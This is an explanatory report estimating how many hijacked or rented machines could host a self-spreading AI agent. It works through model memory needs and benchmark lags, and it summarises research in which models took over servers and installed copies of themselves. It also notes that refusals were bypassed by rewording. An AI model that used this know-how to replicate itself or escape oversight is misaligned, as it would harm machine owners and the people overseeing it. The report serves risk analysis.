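# Which Hijacked or Rented Machines Could Host a Capable AI Agent

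## Why an AI agent needs a larger machine than ordinary malware

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, that pursues a task over many steps. It could run on hijacked computers, as malware does, or on computers that someone rents for it. Ordinary malware fits in kilobytes or a few megabytes and runs on almost any device. An agent that runs its own model on the machine needs gigabytes of fast memory, which many machines lack. Fewer computers could therefore host such an agent than malware can infect, and how many fewer depends on the model and on the hardware people have.

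SQL Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that spread in January 2003, was 376 bytes long. A language model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits per parameter, takes up about 13.5 gigabytes (GB), which is about 36 million times as much.

### How little room malware takes

*The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer's size as 404 bytes including network headers, so a complete copy travelled in a single packet. The San Diego Supercomputer Center compared the worm's 376 bytes of instructions to a paragraph of text. Slammer entered through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software, so every machine it could infect already had enough memory to run a database, and a few hundred bytes more made no difference. Other worms of the period were larger but still tiny, at about 4 kilobytes for Code Red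 and 60 for Nimda, according to the same paper.

Mirai, which infected internet-connected cameras, video recorders and routers from 2016 onwards, is better evidence on memory because those devices had so little. *ELF_MIRAI.E*, an entry in the security company Trend Micro's threat catalogue, lists a sample from December 2016 at 76,952 bytes. Later variants that the company's analysts measured were also small. Wilbert Luy measured one from 2019 at 87,192 bytes, Jemimah Mae Molina one from 2020 at 30,840 bytes, and Aguas, in *Trojan.Linux.MIRAI.E*, one from 2024 at 55,408 bytes.

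Cao, Guan and colleagues (2017), in *Hey, you, keep away from my device*, examined a Dahua video recorder of a model that Mirai could infect. It had 43 megabytes (MB) of working memory in total. Mirai ran only in that memory, alongside the recorder's operating system, and infected devices kept doing their normal job. The bot must therefore have needed well under 43 MB on this recorder.

WannaCry, the ransomware worm of 2017, is the largest of the three at 3,723,264 bytes. Panda Security (2017), an antivirus company, found only about 37 kilobytes of program code in the file. Embedded resources, mostly a second program, made up 94.5 percent. The US government report *MIFR-10124171* (US-CERT, 2017) lists the same file size and identifies the file as a 32-bit Windows program. A 32-bit program can address at most 4 GB of memory, less than a third of what the 27-billion-parameter model occupies.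 WannaCry surely needed far less than 4 GB, since it ran on ordinary office computers.

| Program | File size | Memory it had to fit into | Copies that would fill 13.5 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Slammer (2003) | 376 bytes | Whatever a SQL Server machine had to spare | About 36 million |
| Mirai (December 2016 sample) | 76,952 bytes | Part of 43 MB, on one video recorder | About 175,000 |
| WannaCry (2017) | 3,723,264 bytes | Under 4 GB, the limit for a 32-bit program | About 3,600 |

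The memory column matters most for counting hosts. A file can be stored on a cheap disk, but a running program needs working memory. The model needs 13.5 GB, more than 300 times the Dahua recorder's total memory.

### What an agent is made of

Nearly all of an agent's size comes from its model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learned in training. The agent also needs two pieces of ordinary software, an inference program that runs the model and a harness that connects it to the outside world.

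Qwen3.8-27B, for example, is a model with 27 billion parameters that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, released on 14 August 2026. It is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights. The model reads and writes text one token at a time, and a token is often part of a word. Qwen lists a vocabulary of about 248,000 tokens and a context length of 262,144 tokens, which is the most text the model can take into account at once. The computer has to read through the weights again to produce each new token, so they have to be in fast memory rather than on a disk.

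Model developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so 27 billion weights take up 54 GB. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces quality somewhat. At four bits (half a byte) each, the same 27 billion weights take up the 13.5 GB given above.

Some people compress models further. In *Qwen3.6 27B i1 GGUF*, mradermacher offers downloads of the previous 27-billion-parameter model, the smallest of which is 7.2 GB and labelled "for the desperate". Even that version is about 19 million times the size of Slammer and would need the entire memory of more than 160 Dahua recorders.

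In practice, the model needs more than 13.5 GB at 4 bits. A quantized file also holds scaling factors for groups of weights, and it often keeps some of the more sensitive weights at higher precision. Running the model takes additional memory for the text it is processing. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B*, a guide from a company that publishes quantized models, recommends 17 to 19 GB of total memory at 4 bits, 31 GB at 8 bits and 56 GB for the unquantized model. Unsloth's figures for the earlier Qwen3.6-27B were 18, 30 and 55 GB.

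These few gigabytes matter a good deal to an estimate. With a requirement of 13.5 GB, every machine with 16 GB of suitable memory counts as a possible host. Raising the requirement to 17 to 19 GB excludes all of those machines, unless the estimate also includes a 3-bit version, for which Unsloth recommends 13 to 16 GB. Someone could report either count as the number of machines able to run a 27-billion-parameter model.

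The kind of memory also affects how fast a model runs. A graphics card has its own fast memory, called VRAM, beside its graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that does many calculations at once. Apple-silicon Macs instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics unit share. Most other computers also have ordinary RAM, which can hold a model but usually delivers the weights to the chip more slowly, so the model generates text more slowly. Unsloth's figures add RAM and VRAM together, so they are a good guide to whether a model will fit but a poor guide to how fast it will run. A machine without enough combined memory can keep part of the model on disk, as Unsloth notes, but the model then runs even more slowly.

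The inference program loads the model's weights and does the arithmetic. Qwen points users to several such programs, including llama.cpp for a wide range of hardware, MLX for Apple-silicon Macs and vLLM for high-volume serving. None of them comes with the weights, which can run under any program that supports them.

The harness gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. It passes the task to the model as text, runs the commands the model writes in reply, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. Harness and model often come from different makers. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B*, the April 2026 announcement of the earlier model, lists OpenClaw, Claude Code and Qwen Code as compatible harnesses. Qwen ran many of its coding tests of the newer model in Claude Code, made by the rival developer Anthropic. Switching harnesses barely changes how much memory the weights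 need.

An agent's tasks can require substantial computing resources even when its harness needs few. For one benchmark of command-line tasks, Alibaba Cloud set an allowance of 32 CPUs and 48 GB of RAM. Many tasks need far less, but an agent that compiles large programs or searches big files will need memory on top of what its model uses.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) describe the closest thing to a working example, an AI-driven worm they built for research and tested on an isolated network. It is divided in the same way, into an open-weight model small enough for a single GPU and the software framework around it. The researchers ruled out frontier models, the most capable ones available, because they need too much computing power for malware that has to run without an outside provider. Open-weight models can be just as demanding. Two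 days before releasing the 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen released one with 2.4 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits per weight takes up about 1.2 terabytes, almost 90 times as much as the smaller model.

### Infected machines, capable machines and the host pool

A scripted bot, meaning a program that follows fixed instructions, can run on nearly every device it infects. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) estimated that Mirai peaked at about 600,000 infections on what it called "some of the Internet's least powerful hosts", and attributed part of the botnet's reach to behaviour simple enough for many kinds of device. Mirai's descendants still target routers, video recorders and cameras, according to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*. An agent that carries a 27-billion-parameter model could not run on any of 600,000 devices like the Dahua recorder.

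Large botnet figures therefore make poor evidence about AI agents unless someone has checked the hardware behind them. Three quantities are easy to run together here:

- An **infected machine** is one on which somebody else's program runs without the owner's consent. Its memory may be of any size.
- A **capable machine** has the memory and speed to run a stated model usefully, whether or not anyone could take it over.
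- The **host pool** is the set of capable machines that an agent could plausibly obtain and keep running on.

A hijacked camera is infected but not capable. A gaming computer with a large graphics card is capable, but it belongs to the host pool only if an agent could plausibly get onto it and stay there. A rented server can belong to the host pool even if nobody has infected it. Every machine in the host pool is therefore capable, but the pool may overlap very little with the machines that malware infects today. The second definition includes the word "stated" because a computer can be capable of running the 27-billion-parameter model but not the one with 2.4 trillion.

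Even the number of infected machines is hard to establish. Over seven months, Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's scanning traffic from 55.4 million internet addresses, more than 90 times their estimate of the peak number of infections. Devices change address, so one camera can be counted many times, and a total over several months also includes machines that were never infected at the same time. The researchers warned against using raw address counts to measure a botnet's size and instead counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour.

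They also tried to identify the infected devices from the text that devices send when another computer connects, and could name a type, model or maker in just under a third of cases. Botnet data seldom shows how many machines in a botnet have 20 GB of fast memory, so that number has to come from separate evidence about what hardware people own, such as sales records and surveys.

In an experiment by Guan and colleagues, a worm infected machines that could not run its model. The test network had 33 hosts, including Linux servers, Windows machines and small internet-connected devices, and across 15 runs the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 of them. Only hosts with a GPU could run the model. The other infected machines ran the surrounding software, or harness, and sent their queries to a GPU host. The average of 20.4 therefore counts machines that ran the harness, only some of which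 could also run the model.

An agent with its harness on one machine and its model on another is a remote-inference agent. It can include very small devices, but each depends on a capable machine elsewhere, so an estimate that counts them as full hosts will be far too high. The 27-billion-parameter model would not have fitted on most of Mirai's devices in 2016 and does not fit on their equivalents now, though whether they could use or share a model over the network is a separate question.

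To estimate how many machines could host an AI agent, an analyst first chooses a model and works out how much memory, speed and storage it needs. The analyst then counts the machines in the installed base (devices in use, not those sold in a year) that meet these requirements, and subtracts those that an agent could neither hijack nor rent, or could not keep. An error in choosing the model carries through every later step, because a model too weak for the task produces a large count of machines on which the agent would accomplish nothing.

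## Deciding which model counts as capable

The number of machines that could host an AI agent depends heavily on which model the agent has to run. A data centre with 1,800 GPUs that each have 80 GB of memory, a common size for data-centre cards, could hold 1,800 copies of a model that fits on one card. It could hold at most 100 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, because each copy takes up at least 18 cards. The gap is wider still among home computers, where a gaming PC with a large graphics card can hold a 27-billion-parameter model but has far too little memory for Kimi.

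Three reference models cover this range.

| Reference model | Current example | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Smallest hardware that holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB | One gaming graphics card with 24 GB |
| 80 GB model | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion, 10 billion active | 61 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU |
| Trillion-class model | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion, about 104 billion active | 1.4 terabytes (TB) | Eighteen 80 GB GPUs |

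The 27B model is dense, meaning it uses all its weights for every token. The other two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights, the active parameters, for each token. This makes them faster than dense models of the same size, but they need just as much memory because they keep all their weights loaded.

The experiments described below used Qwen3.6-27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.8-27B. The two models need about the same memory, so a count of the machines that can run one also applies to the other.

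The 80 GB model represents any model that fits on a single data-centre card. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, is about the same size as the Qwen model in the table. At 4 bits per weight, either one leaves somewhat under 20 GB of the card free for the text the model is working on, but neither would fit at 8 bits.

Moonshot AI describes its *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* as "3T-class", and the model's download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report by 问舟 (2026) on the Chinese technology site ITHome, is the source for the number of active parameters. It also puts the weights at about 5.6 TB in 16-bit form and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. An estimate for "a trillion-parameter model" should name the model, because the label covers models with different hardware needs. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, has 1.1 trillion parameters.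 Its weights take up about 550 GB at 4 bits and fit on seven 80 GB cards, so a single server with eight such cards could hold it. Kimi would need three of those servers working together.

### Whether the agent must carry its own weights

The most capable models are closed, meaning that their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. An agent that runs on a closed model and has to keep using that same model elsewhere would need a stolen copy of the weights and enough hardware to run them. Developers seldom publish the size of closed models. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Inherent Laboratories, 2026) cites an estimate of 5 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If that is right, the weights take up 2.5 TB at 4 bits per parameter and fill at least 32 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best available stand-in for a closed model because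 its size is public, but it may well need less hardware than a closed model would.

An agent that only has to get a task done can use any open-weight model that is good enough, which may reduce the requirement from terabytes to 13.5 GB. The new machine then runs a different agent, with the smaller model's abilities. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested this kind of substitution at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from Anthropic, could not reach its own weights, so the researchers had it install a Qwen model on the machines it took over. Any further spread from those machines would have depended on Qwen. Air and colleagues note that a closed model might also narrow the gap in ability by distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs.

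A small model can also direct a large one. Inherent Laboratories trained a 27-billion-parameter model called Faraday to supervise GPT-5.5 in replicating published research, and the pair did better than GPT-5.5 alone. Faraday would fit on a gaming computer, but GPT-5.5 runs in a data centre. OpenAI can cut off access to it, so the pair cannot run without a provider.

An agent that must keep frontier weights needs at least enough hardware to run a model with roughly a trillion parameters. If the agent can use a smaller model, more machines could host it, but an analyst has to ask how much ability it would lose.

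### How far open models trail the frontier

Researchers usually express this loss as a lag. They take an open model's score on some test and find when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to the Progress Index, a composite score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December its lag had grown to 93 days, because another 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind on the same date. Earlier models' lags at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 days for DeepSeek-R1. Raschka compared only models that the public could use, so open models may be further behind those that laboratories run internally.

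The research group Epoch AI finds a similar lag with its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026 to about May. An earlier edition, *Open weights vs closed weights models*, gave three months. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for an agent that has to break into machines. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A model half a year behind can still have considerable skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an index of the group's research, lists an experiment from the same month in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

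All these figures describe the best open models of any size, which are now very large, so they apply to the trillion-class model and are too favourable for the other two. The main source for small models is a 2025 Epoch AI analysis of what a single top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run. The best models for that card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. The newest models in the analysis's data are from August 2025.

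A hosted version of Qwen's 35B-A3B model, which has 35 billion parameters and would fit on the same gaming card at 4 bits, scored 144.9 on Epoch's Capabilities Index in February 2026. That is between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, released in February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, released in April 2025). The small model was therefore about ten to twelve months behind, at the slow end of the 2025 range. This is only one model, and Epoch's uncertainty interval for its score runs from 141 to 151, but the result gives no reason to think that small models have caught up since 2025. On the same index, gpt-oss-120b, an older 80 GB model, scored 140.8. The Qwen model scored slightly higher with less than a third of the parameters, although the two uncertainty intervals overlap, so an older 80 GB model is not necessarily more capable than a recent small one.

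### Why benchmarks may flatter small models

How far open models lag behind a given closed model depends a good deal on the test. Raschka's 71 days run from OpenAI's release of GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 to the release of Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* used a different set of benchmarks and found that no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, a lag of about seven months.

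Small models' results can vary just as much between benchmarks. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemma 3 27B, from March 2025, was within five months of the closed frontier on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. It was about a year behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and a developer could cite either figure.

Such differences arise partly because developers tune models to perform well on known tests. They can train on material that resembles the questions, or choose among versions of a model by their benchmark scores. Neither practice requires cheating, but both can raise a score more than they improve the model's other work. Epoch warned in 2025 that small open models are more likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, and that their real lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. A small model also has fewer weights to store knowledge,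 so a developer who wants a good score has to be more selective about what it learns.

Private benchmarks, whose questions are not public, are harder to tune for. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. Tuning is the obvious explanation, though the private tests may also cover skills at which open models are weaker for other reasons. The comparison covers open models in general, and the difference is probably larger for small models if Epoch is right about them.

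Even with the scores fixed, an open model's estimated lag can depend on which closed models an analyst compares it with. In the comments on *How far behind are open models*, a reader calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, was five months behind when compared with three closed models from November 2025, but eight to nine months behind when compared with Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has reached a similar view from experience with the models. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he expects companies to increasingly adopt open models for repetitive automation. *My bets on open models mid 2026*, another site's summary of that post, quotes his judgement that closed models "tend to be more robust and generally useful" than open models with similar scores. An agent on a hijacked machine would need that robustness because it has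 to recover from errors on unfamiliar systems with nobody there to correct it.

A prudent estimate is therefore that the 27B model lags by at least 6 to 12 months, and possibly by a year or more on unfamiliar work.

### Scores on long tasks

Most of the tests above consist of separate questions, but an agent works through many steps, and an early mistake can ruin the later ones. Tests of long tasks more closely resemble the work a host machine would have to support.

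Kimi K3.1 Pro does well on tests of coding agents. It scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on realistic command-line tasks, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra 58.2 percent. On Moonshot's own benchmark of long coding projects, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent, up from 55.95 percent for its predecessor, Kimi K3. The two models are the same size, so the improvement came from further training and did not change the hardware needed to run the model.

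Kimi does less well on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real use. Its operators estimate how much better or worse each model does than the average by looking for signs of success or failure in people's working sessions with agents, such as complaints, corrections and failed commands, rather than by asking users to vote. 问舟 reports that Kimi ranked first among open-weight models over more than 17,500 long sessions, but thirteenth overall. Its estimated advantage over the average model was 5.1 percent, up from 0.9 percent for Kimi K3. A model can evidently score within a point of the leader on a benchmark and still rank behind a dozen others in ordinary use, though some of those may be versions of the same closed model.

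Rankings also go out of date quickly. On launch day, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that Kimi scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Six weeks later, after newer closed models had come out, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put Kimi 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index. Artificial Analysis also changes the index's tests between versions, so Raschka used the Progress Index for comparisons over time.

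A good general score does not guarantee skill at a particular job, either. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks before releasing the weights. The reduction was limited. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above Kimi K3's 33 percent.

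The most relevant evidence for the two smaller reference models comes from two 2026 experiments in which researchers had models take control of other machines and start new copies of an agent on them.

### A worm with an 80 GB model

The worm that Guan and colleagues built used an 80 GB model, as defined in the table above. They used a quantized version of an unnamed open-weight model from 2025, which fits on one A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. They did not train it further.

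Each of the 15 runs lasted seven days and started from a single infected machine. The conditions favoured the worm. Guan and colleagues had planted at least one exploitable weakness on each of the 33 hosts, every host could reach every other, and none had antivirus software or an active firewall. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator control of 23.1 hosts and started a copy of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half the network.

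The worm gained control in only 44 percent of all attempts, including those where it had not correctly identified a weakness. In most of the failures, the model had chosen a sensible approach but written faulty code. The worm still reached most of the network because its copies kept returning to hosts where earlier attempts had failed. A model that fails more often than it succeeds can therefore be capable for this purpose, if it has days to work and nobody interrupts it.

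Guan and colleagues attribute much of the result to their harness, software that supplied technical knowledge the model lacked, kept track of what it had already tried and handled routine steps. They built it because earlier evaluations had found models of this size too weak for such work. With purpose-built copying tools, the worm started a new copy on 88 percent of the hosts it controlled. On three hosts with weaknesses that became public only after the model's training, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts, using published information that the harness retrieved. The same model would probably do worse in a simpler harness.

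None of the infected machines in these runs ran the model itself, not even the five hosts that were meant to have GPUs. The researchers had only 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs and put them all in a shared pool outside the test network, where the infected machines sent their queries. Each run had the equivalent of two GPUs and could make about ten requests to the model at a time. Guan and colleagues compare that to a worm that has already captured a few GPU machines. They think the pool did not inflate the number of hosts reached, but may have made the spread look faster than it would be for a worm starting with one GPU.

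The researchers tested local installation separately, on the five hosts with real GPUs. They gave the agent administrator credentials from the start so the test measured only copying and setup. The agent got a local model running and launched a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts, or 68.8 percent. A copy without a local model worked in 30 of 32, or 93.8 percent. Most of the difference came from difficulty installing the software that runs a model, and the researchers expect a more mature harness would remove much of it.

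These results suggest that if the worm had gained control of all five GPU hosts in the 33-machine network, a success rate of 68.8 percent would have left it with three or four machines running their own model. More attempts might have raised that to five.

### Copying a model from server to server

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested whether an agent could take control of a server, copy a model's weights and harness to it, install an inference program and get the new copy to answer requests. They counted an attempt as successful only if the new copy answered. Each target was a small web application with one deliberately simple weakness.

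The researchers left out attempts in which the model refused to take part. Their main results were as follows.

| Model that made the attempt | Model it installed | Gained full control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 |
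| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

The 27B model did better than a model more than four times its size, but this does not show that size is unimportant. The larger model belongs to an older generation and ran in a different harness. It gained control of the target slightly more often than the 27B model, but fell behind when the agent had to hand the copying over to a second agent. Half of its successful break-ins ended at that point. The samples are also small. By the usual statistical formula, the 95 percent intervals for the two success rates overlap, running from about 22 to 47 percent for the 27B model and from about 10 to 33 percent for the larger one.

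The larger model's 19 percent success rate was for the first target. Its copies then attacked other targets, each with a different weakness, and succeeded in 9 percent of attempts at the second step and 6 percent at the third. In a variant where the agent had to start the next attack by itself, 2 of 32 attempts (6 percent) succeeded. The range of 6 to 19 percent in Palisade's summary comes from these results.

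Counting refusals as failures lowers the success rates a good deal. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 attempts against the first target, so it produced a working copy in only 7 percent of all attempts. The 27B model refused in 11 of 59 attempts, and its overall rate was 27 percent. Air and colleagues found that rewording the task could get around refusals, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals away. The rates that exclude refusals are therefore more realistic for a malicious operator, while the overall rates apply to an unmodified model.

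Claude Opus 4.6 had by far the highest success rate, at 81 percent, but each of its 29 successes left a Qwen model on the new server rather than a copy of Claude. The rate therefore measures how well a frontier model can install an open one when it has the weights at hand. It does not measure how often Claude could copy itself, which would require Claude's weights and far more hardware, or how often the installed Qwen model would succeed at the next step.

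Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both succeeded in 33 percent of attempts in Palisade's tests, but this does not show that they are equally capable, because their tasks differed. GPT-5.4 had to install the 122-billion-parameter model, which has about 119 GB of weights, and configure two GPUs, while Qwen3.6-27B only had to copy its own smaller weights to a server with one GPU.

Air and colleagues also ran one continuous chain outside the laboratory network. They rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with an 80 GB GPU, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on the first. The model copied itself to the other three, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without further human involvement. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would fail.

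In all these tests the researchers supplied the hardest thing to find, which is a vulnerable server with a suitable GPU. They told the agent which server to attack. The targets had no intrusion detection or other defences, and they stored login details in places where real applications rarely keep them. Air and colleagues themselves think that finding servers that are reachable, exploitable and equipped with enough GPU memory is probably the main obstacle to this kind of spread in practice. A success rate of 33 percent thus applies to machines that have already passed the tests of hardware and access, and an analyst should not apply it to computers in general. (Palisade's public simulator, which The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes, extrapolates from the measured rates to the wider internet.)

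In both experiments, the researchers told the agents to spread, so the results show whether the agents could spread but not whether they would try to on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, which Air and colleagues cite, had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to December 2025.

### What the experiments imply for the reference models

The evidence is strongest for servers with an 80 GB GPU. Models of the two smaller kinds can use these servers to attack poorly defended machines and install working copies of themselves or of the worm. An analyst counting hosts for an agent with those abilities can reasonably include servers with one 80 GB card.

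The case is weaker for gaming computers. Air and colleagues argue that consumer hardware could reproduce their result, because Qwen3.6-27B is below the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI set for models on an RTX 5090. However, they ran it on cards with 80 GB of memory, and the RTX 5090 has 32 GB. A gaming card can therefore hold the model only in quantized form, with less room for the long record of commands and results that an agent builds up. Some failures in Palisade's tests already came from models running out of room for text. The 27B model may well perform nearly as well on a gaming card, but a count that includes gaming computers at the 33 percent rate depends on that untested assumption.

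Neither experiment involved copying a trillion-class model. Its weights at 4 bits are about 12 times the 119 GB that Claude Opus 4.6 had to install, and the agent would have to set up at least 18 GPUs to work as one. But its general scores are far closer to the frontier. It is the right reference for an agent that has to do work only the best models can do, though few machines could hold it.

An estimate also needs a date, because newer models do more with the same memory. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained control of the target in 36 percent of attempts and never produced a working copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, gained control in 81 percent and produced a working copy in 13 percent. Anthropic's models went from 6 percent with Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81 percent with Opus 4.6 nine months later. A server that could host only an ineffective agent early in 2026 may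 host an effective one by the end of the year with the same hardware.

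## Working out the memory, speed and storage a model needs

At 4 bits per weight, the 27B model's weights should take only 13.5 GB of memory, but the model needs about 19 GB to work with a short text and nearly 26 GB with a long one. The 122B model barely fits on an 80 GB card, and Kimi K3.1 Pro needs about 1.6 TB. An analyst can work out these figures from a few published numbers, and can estimate in much the same way how fast a model would generate text on a given machine and how long it would take to copy the model there.

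### Memory for the weights

Weight memory is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by 8 to turn bits into bytes:

weight memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out a model's precision from the size of its weights. In Palisade's experiments, Air and colleagues had agents copy about 119 GB of weights for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. That is 7.8 bits per parameter, so they were evidently using an 8-bit version, which explains why they ran the model on two 80 GB cards instead of one.

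Real 4-bit files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit quantization shrank the files of the models it tested by a factor of about 3.4 rather than 4. That is equivalent to 4.7 bits per weight, or 15.9 GB for a 27-billion-parameter model. Very large models seem to exceed the formula by less. Kimi K3, which has as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 TB in its native 4-bit format, according to Thunder Compute, a GPU rental company. That is 11 percent more than the formula's 1.4 TB, and it raises the minimum number of 80 GB cards from 18 to 20. By the same two ratios, the 122-billion-parameter model would take up 68 to 72 GB, compared with 61 GB by the formula.

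The actual file size is the best guide, and model download pages usually list it. If the size isn't listed, an analyst should add 10 to 20 percent to the formula's result at 4 bits.

### Memory for the text the model is working on

For each token it reads or writes, a model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it consults when it produces later tokens. It stores them in the key-value cache so that it does not have to compute them again. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text:

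cache in bytes = 2 × *L* × *H* × *d* × *b* × *n*

- *L* is the number of layers in the model that keep a growing cache.
- *H* is the number of key-value heads in each of those layers. Heads work side by side, and each has its own keys and values.
- *d* is the head dimension, the count of numbers in one key or one value.
- *b* is the number of bytes used to store each number, which is 2 at 16 bits.
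- *n* is the number of tokens in the text.

The 2 at the front is there because the model stores both a key and a value.

*Minima-KV* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026) works out the cache size for Qwen3.6-27B, the model that copied itself across four servers in Palisade's demonstration. The model has 16 layers whose cache grows with the text, 4 key-value heads and a head dimension of 256, so each token takes 2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes. A text of 32,768 tokens needs 2.1 GB and one of 131,072 tokens needs 8.6 GB. At the model's full context length of 262,144 tokens, the cache reaches 17.2 GB, more than the weights take up at 4 bits.

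FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers, measured an 8-bit version of the same model with an 8-bit cache. The cache held 1,016,288 tokens in about 34 GB spread over four graphics cards, which is within about 2 percent of the formula. The weights were further from the estimate, at about 33.5 GB instead of 27 GB.

It is easy to enter the wrong number of layers or heads into the formula. Alibaba Cloud lists 64 layers for Qwen3.6-27B, but 48 of them keep a summary of fixed size, and only the other 16 have a cache that grows. Entering 64 gives 34 GB for 131,072 tokens, which would wrongly exclude every gaming computer. Llama 3 70B, an older model from Meta, has 64 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values, and the formula needs the 8. *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) calculates a cache of 336 GB for 128,000 tokens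 using 64, and the correct size of about 42 GB using 8.

*The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the correct figure for Llama as 327,680 bytes of cache per token. Even that is five times what Qwen3.6-27B needs, so an estimate that borrows its cache allowance from an older model such as Llama will set the memory requirement too high.

Kimi's cache is small compared with its 1.56 TB of weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, of which 24 use multi-head latent attention, which compresses the cache. In DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design, the compressed cache takes 1,152 bytes per token in each layer. If Kimi's is the same size, it needs about 28 kilobytes per token, or 3.6 GB for 131,072 tokens and 29 GB for its full context of about a million. 问舟 reports that Moonshot replaced some of these layers with a different type in Kimi K3.1 Pro, so these figures are approximate.

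Operators can compress the cache as well as the weights. Storing it at 8 bits halves the figures above. Kozyrev and Maiboroda report compressing it further, to about 18.3 kibibytes per token for Qwen3.6-27B, which would reduce the cache for 131,072 tokens to 2.5 GB. They did not test agents, but in their main quality tests, on finding facts in long texts and answering questions about them, scores stayed within one percentage point of those with an uncompressed cache.

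### Overhead and the resulting thresholds

The inference program also needs working space for intermediate results and usually reserves some memory in advance. One gigabyte per graphics card is a reasonable allowance for a single agent, though programs differ. For the 27B model with 32,768 tokens of text, the total is 15.9 + 2.1 + 1 = 19 GB, the top of the 17 to 19 GB range that Unsloth recommends.

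| Reference model | Weights in a real 4-bit file | Cache, 32,768 tokens | Cache, 131,072 tokens | Overhead | Total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27B model | 15.9 GB | 2.1 GB | 8.6 GB | 1 GB | 19 to 26 GB | 24 GB of fast memory |
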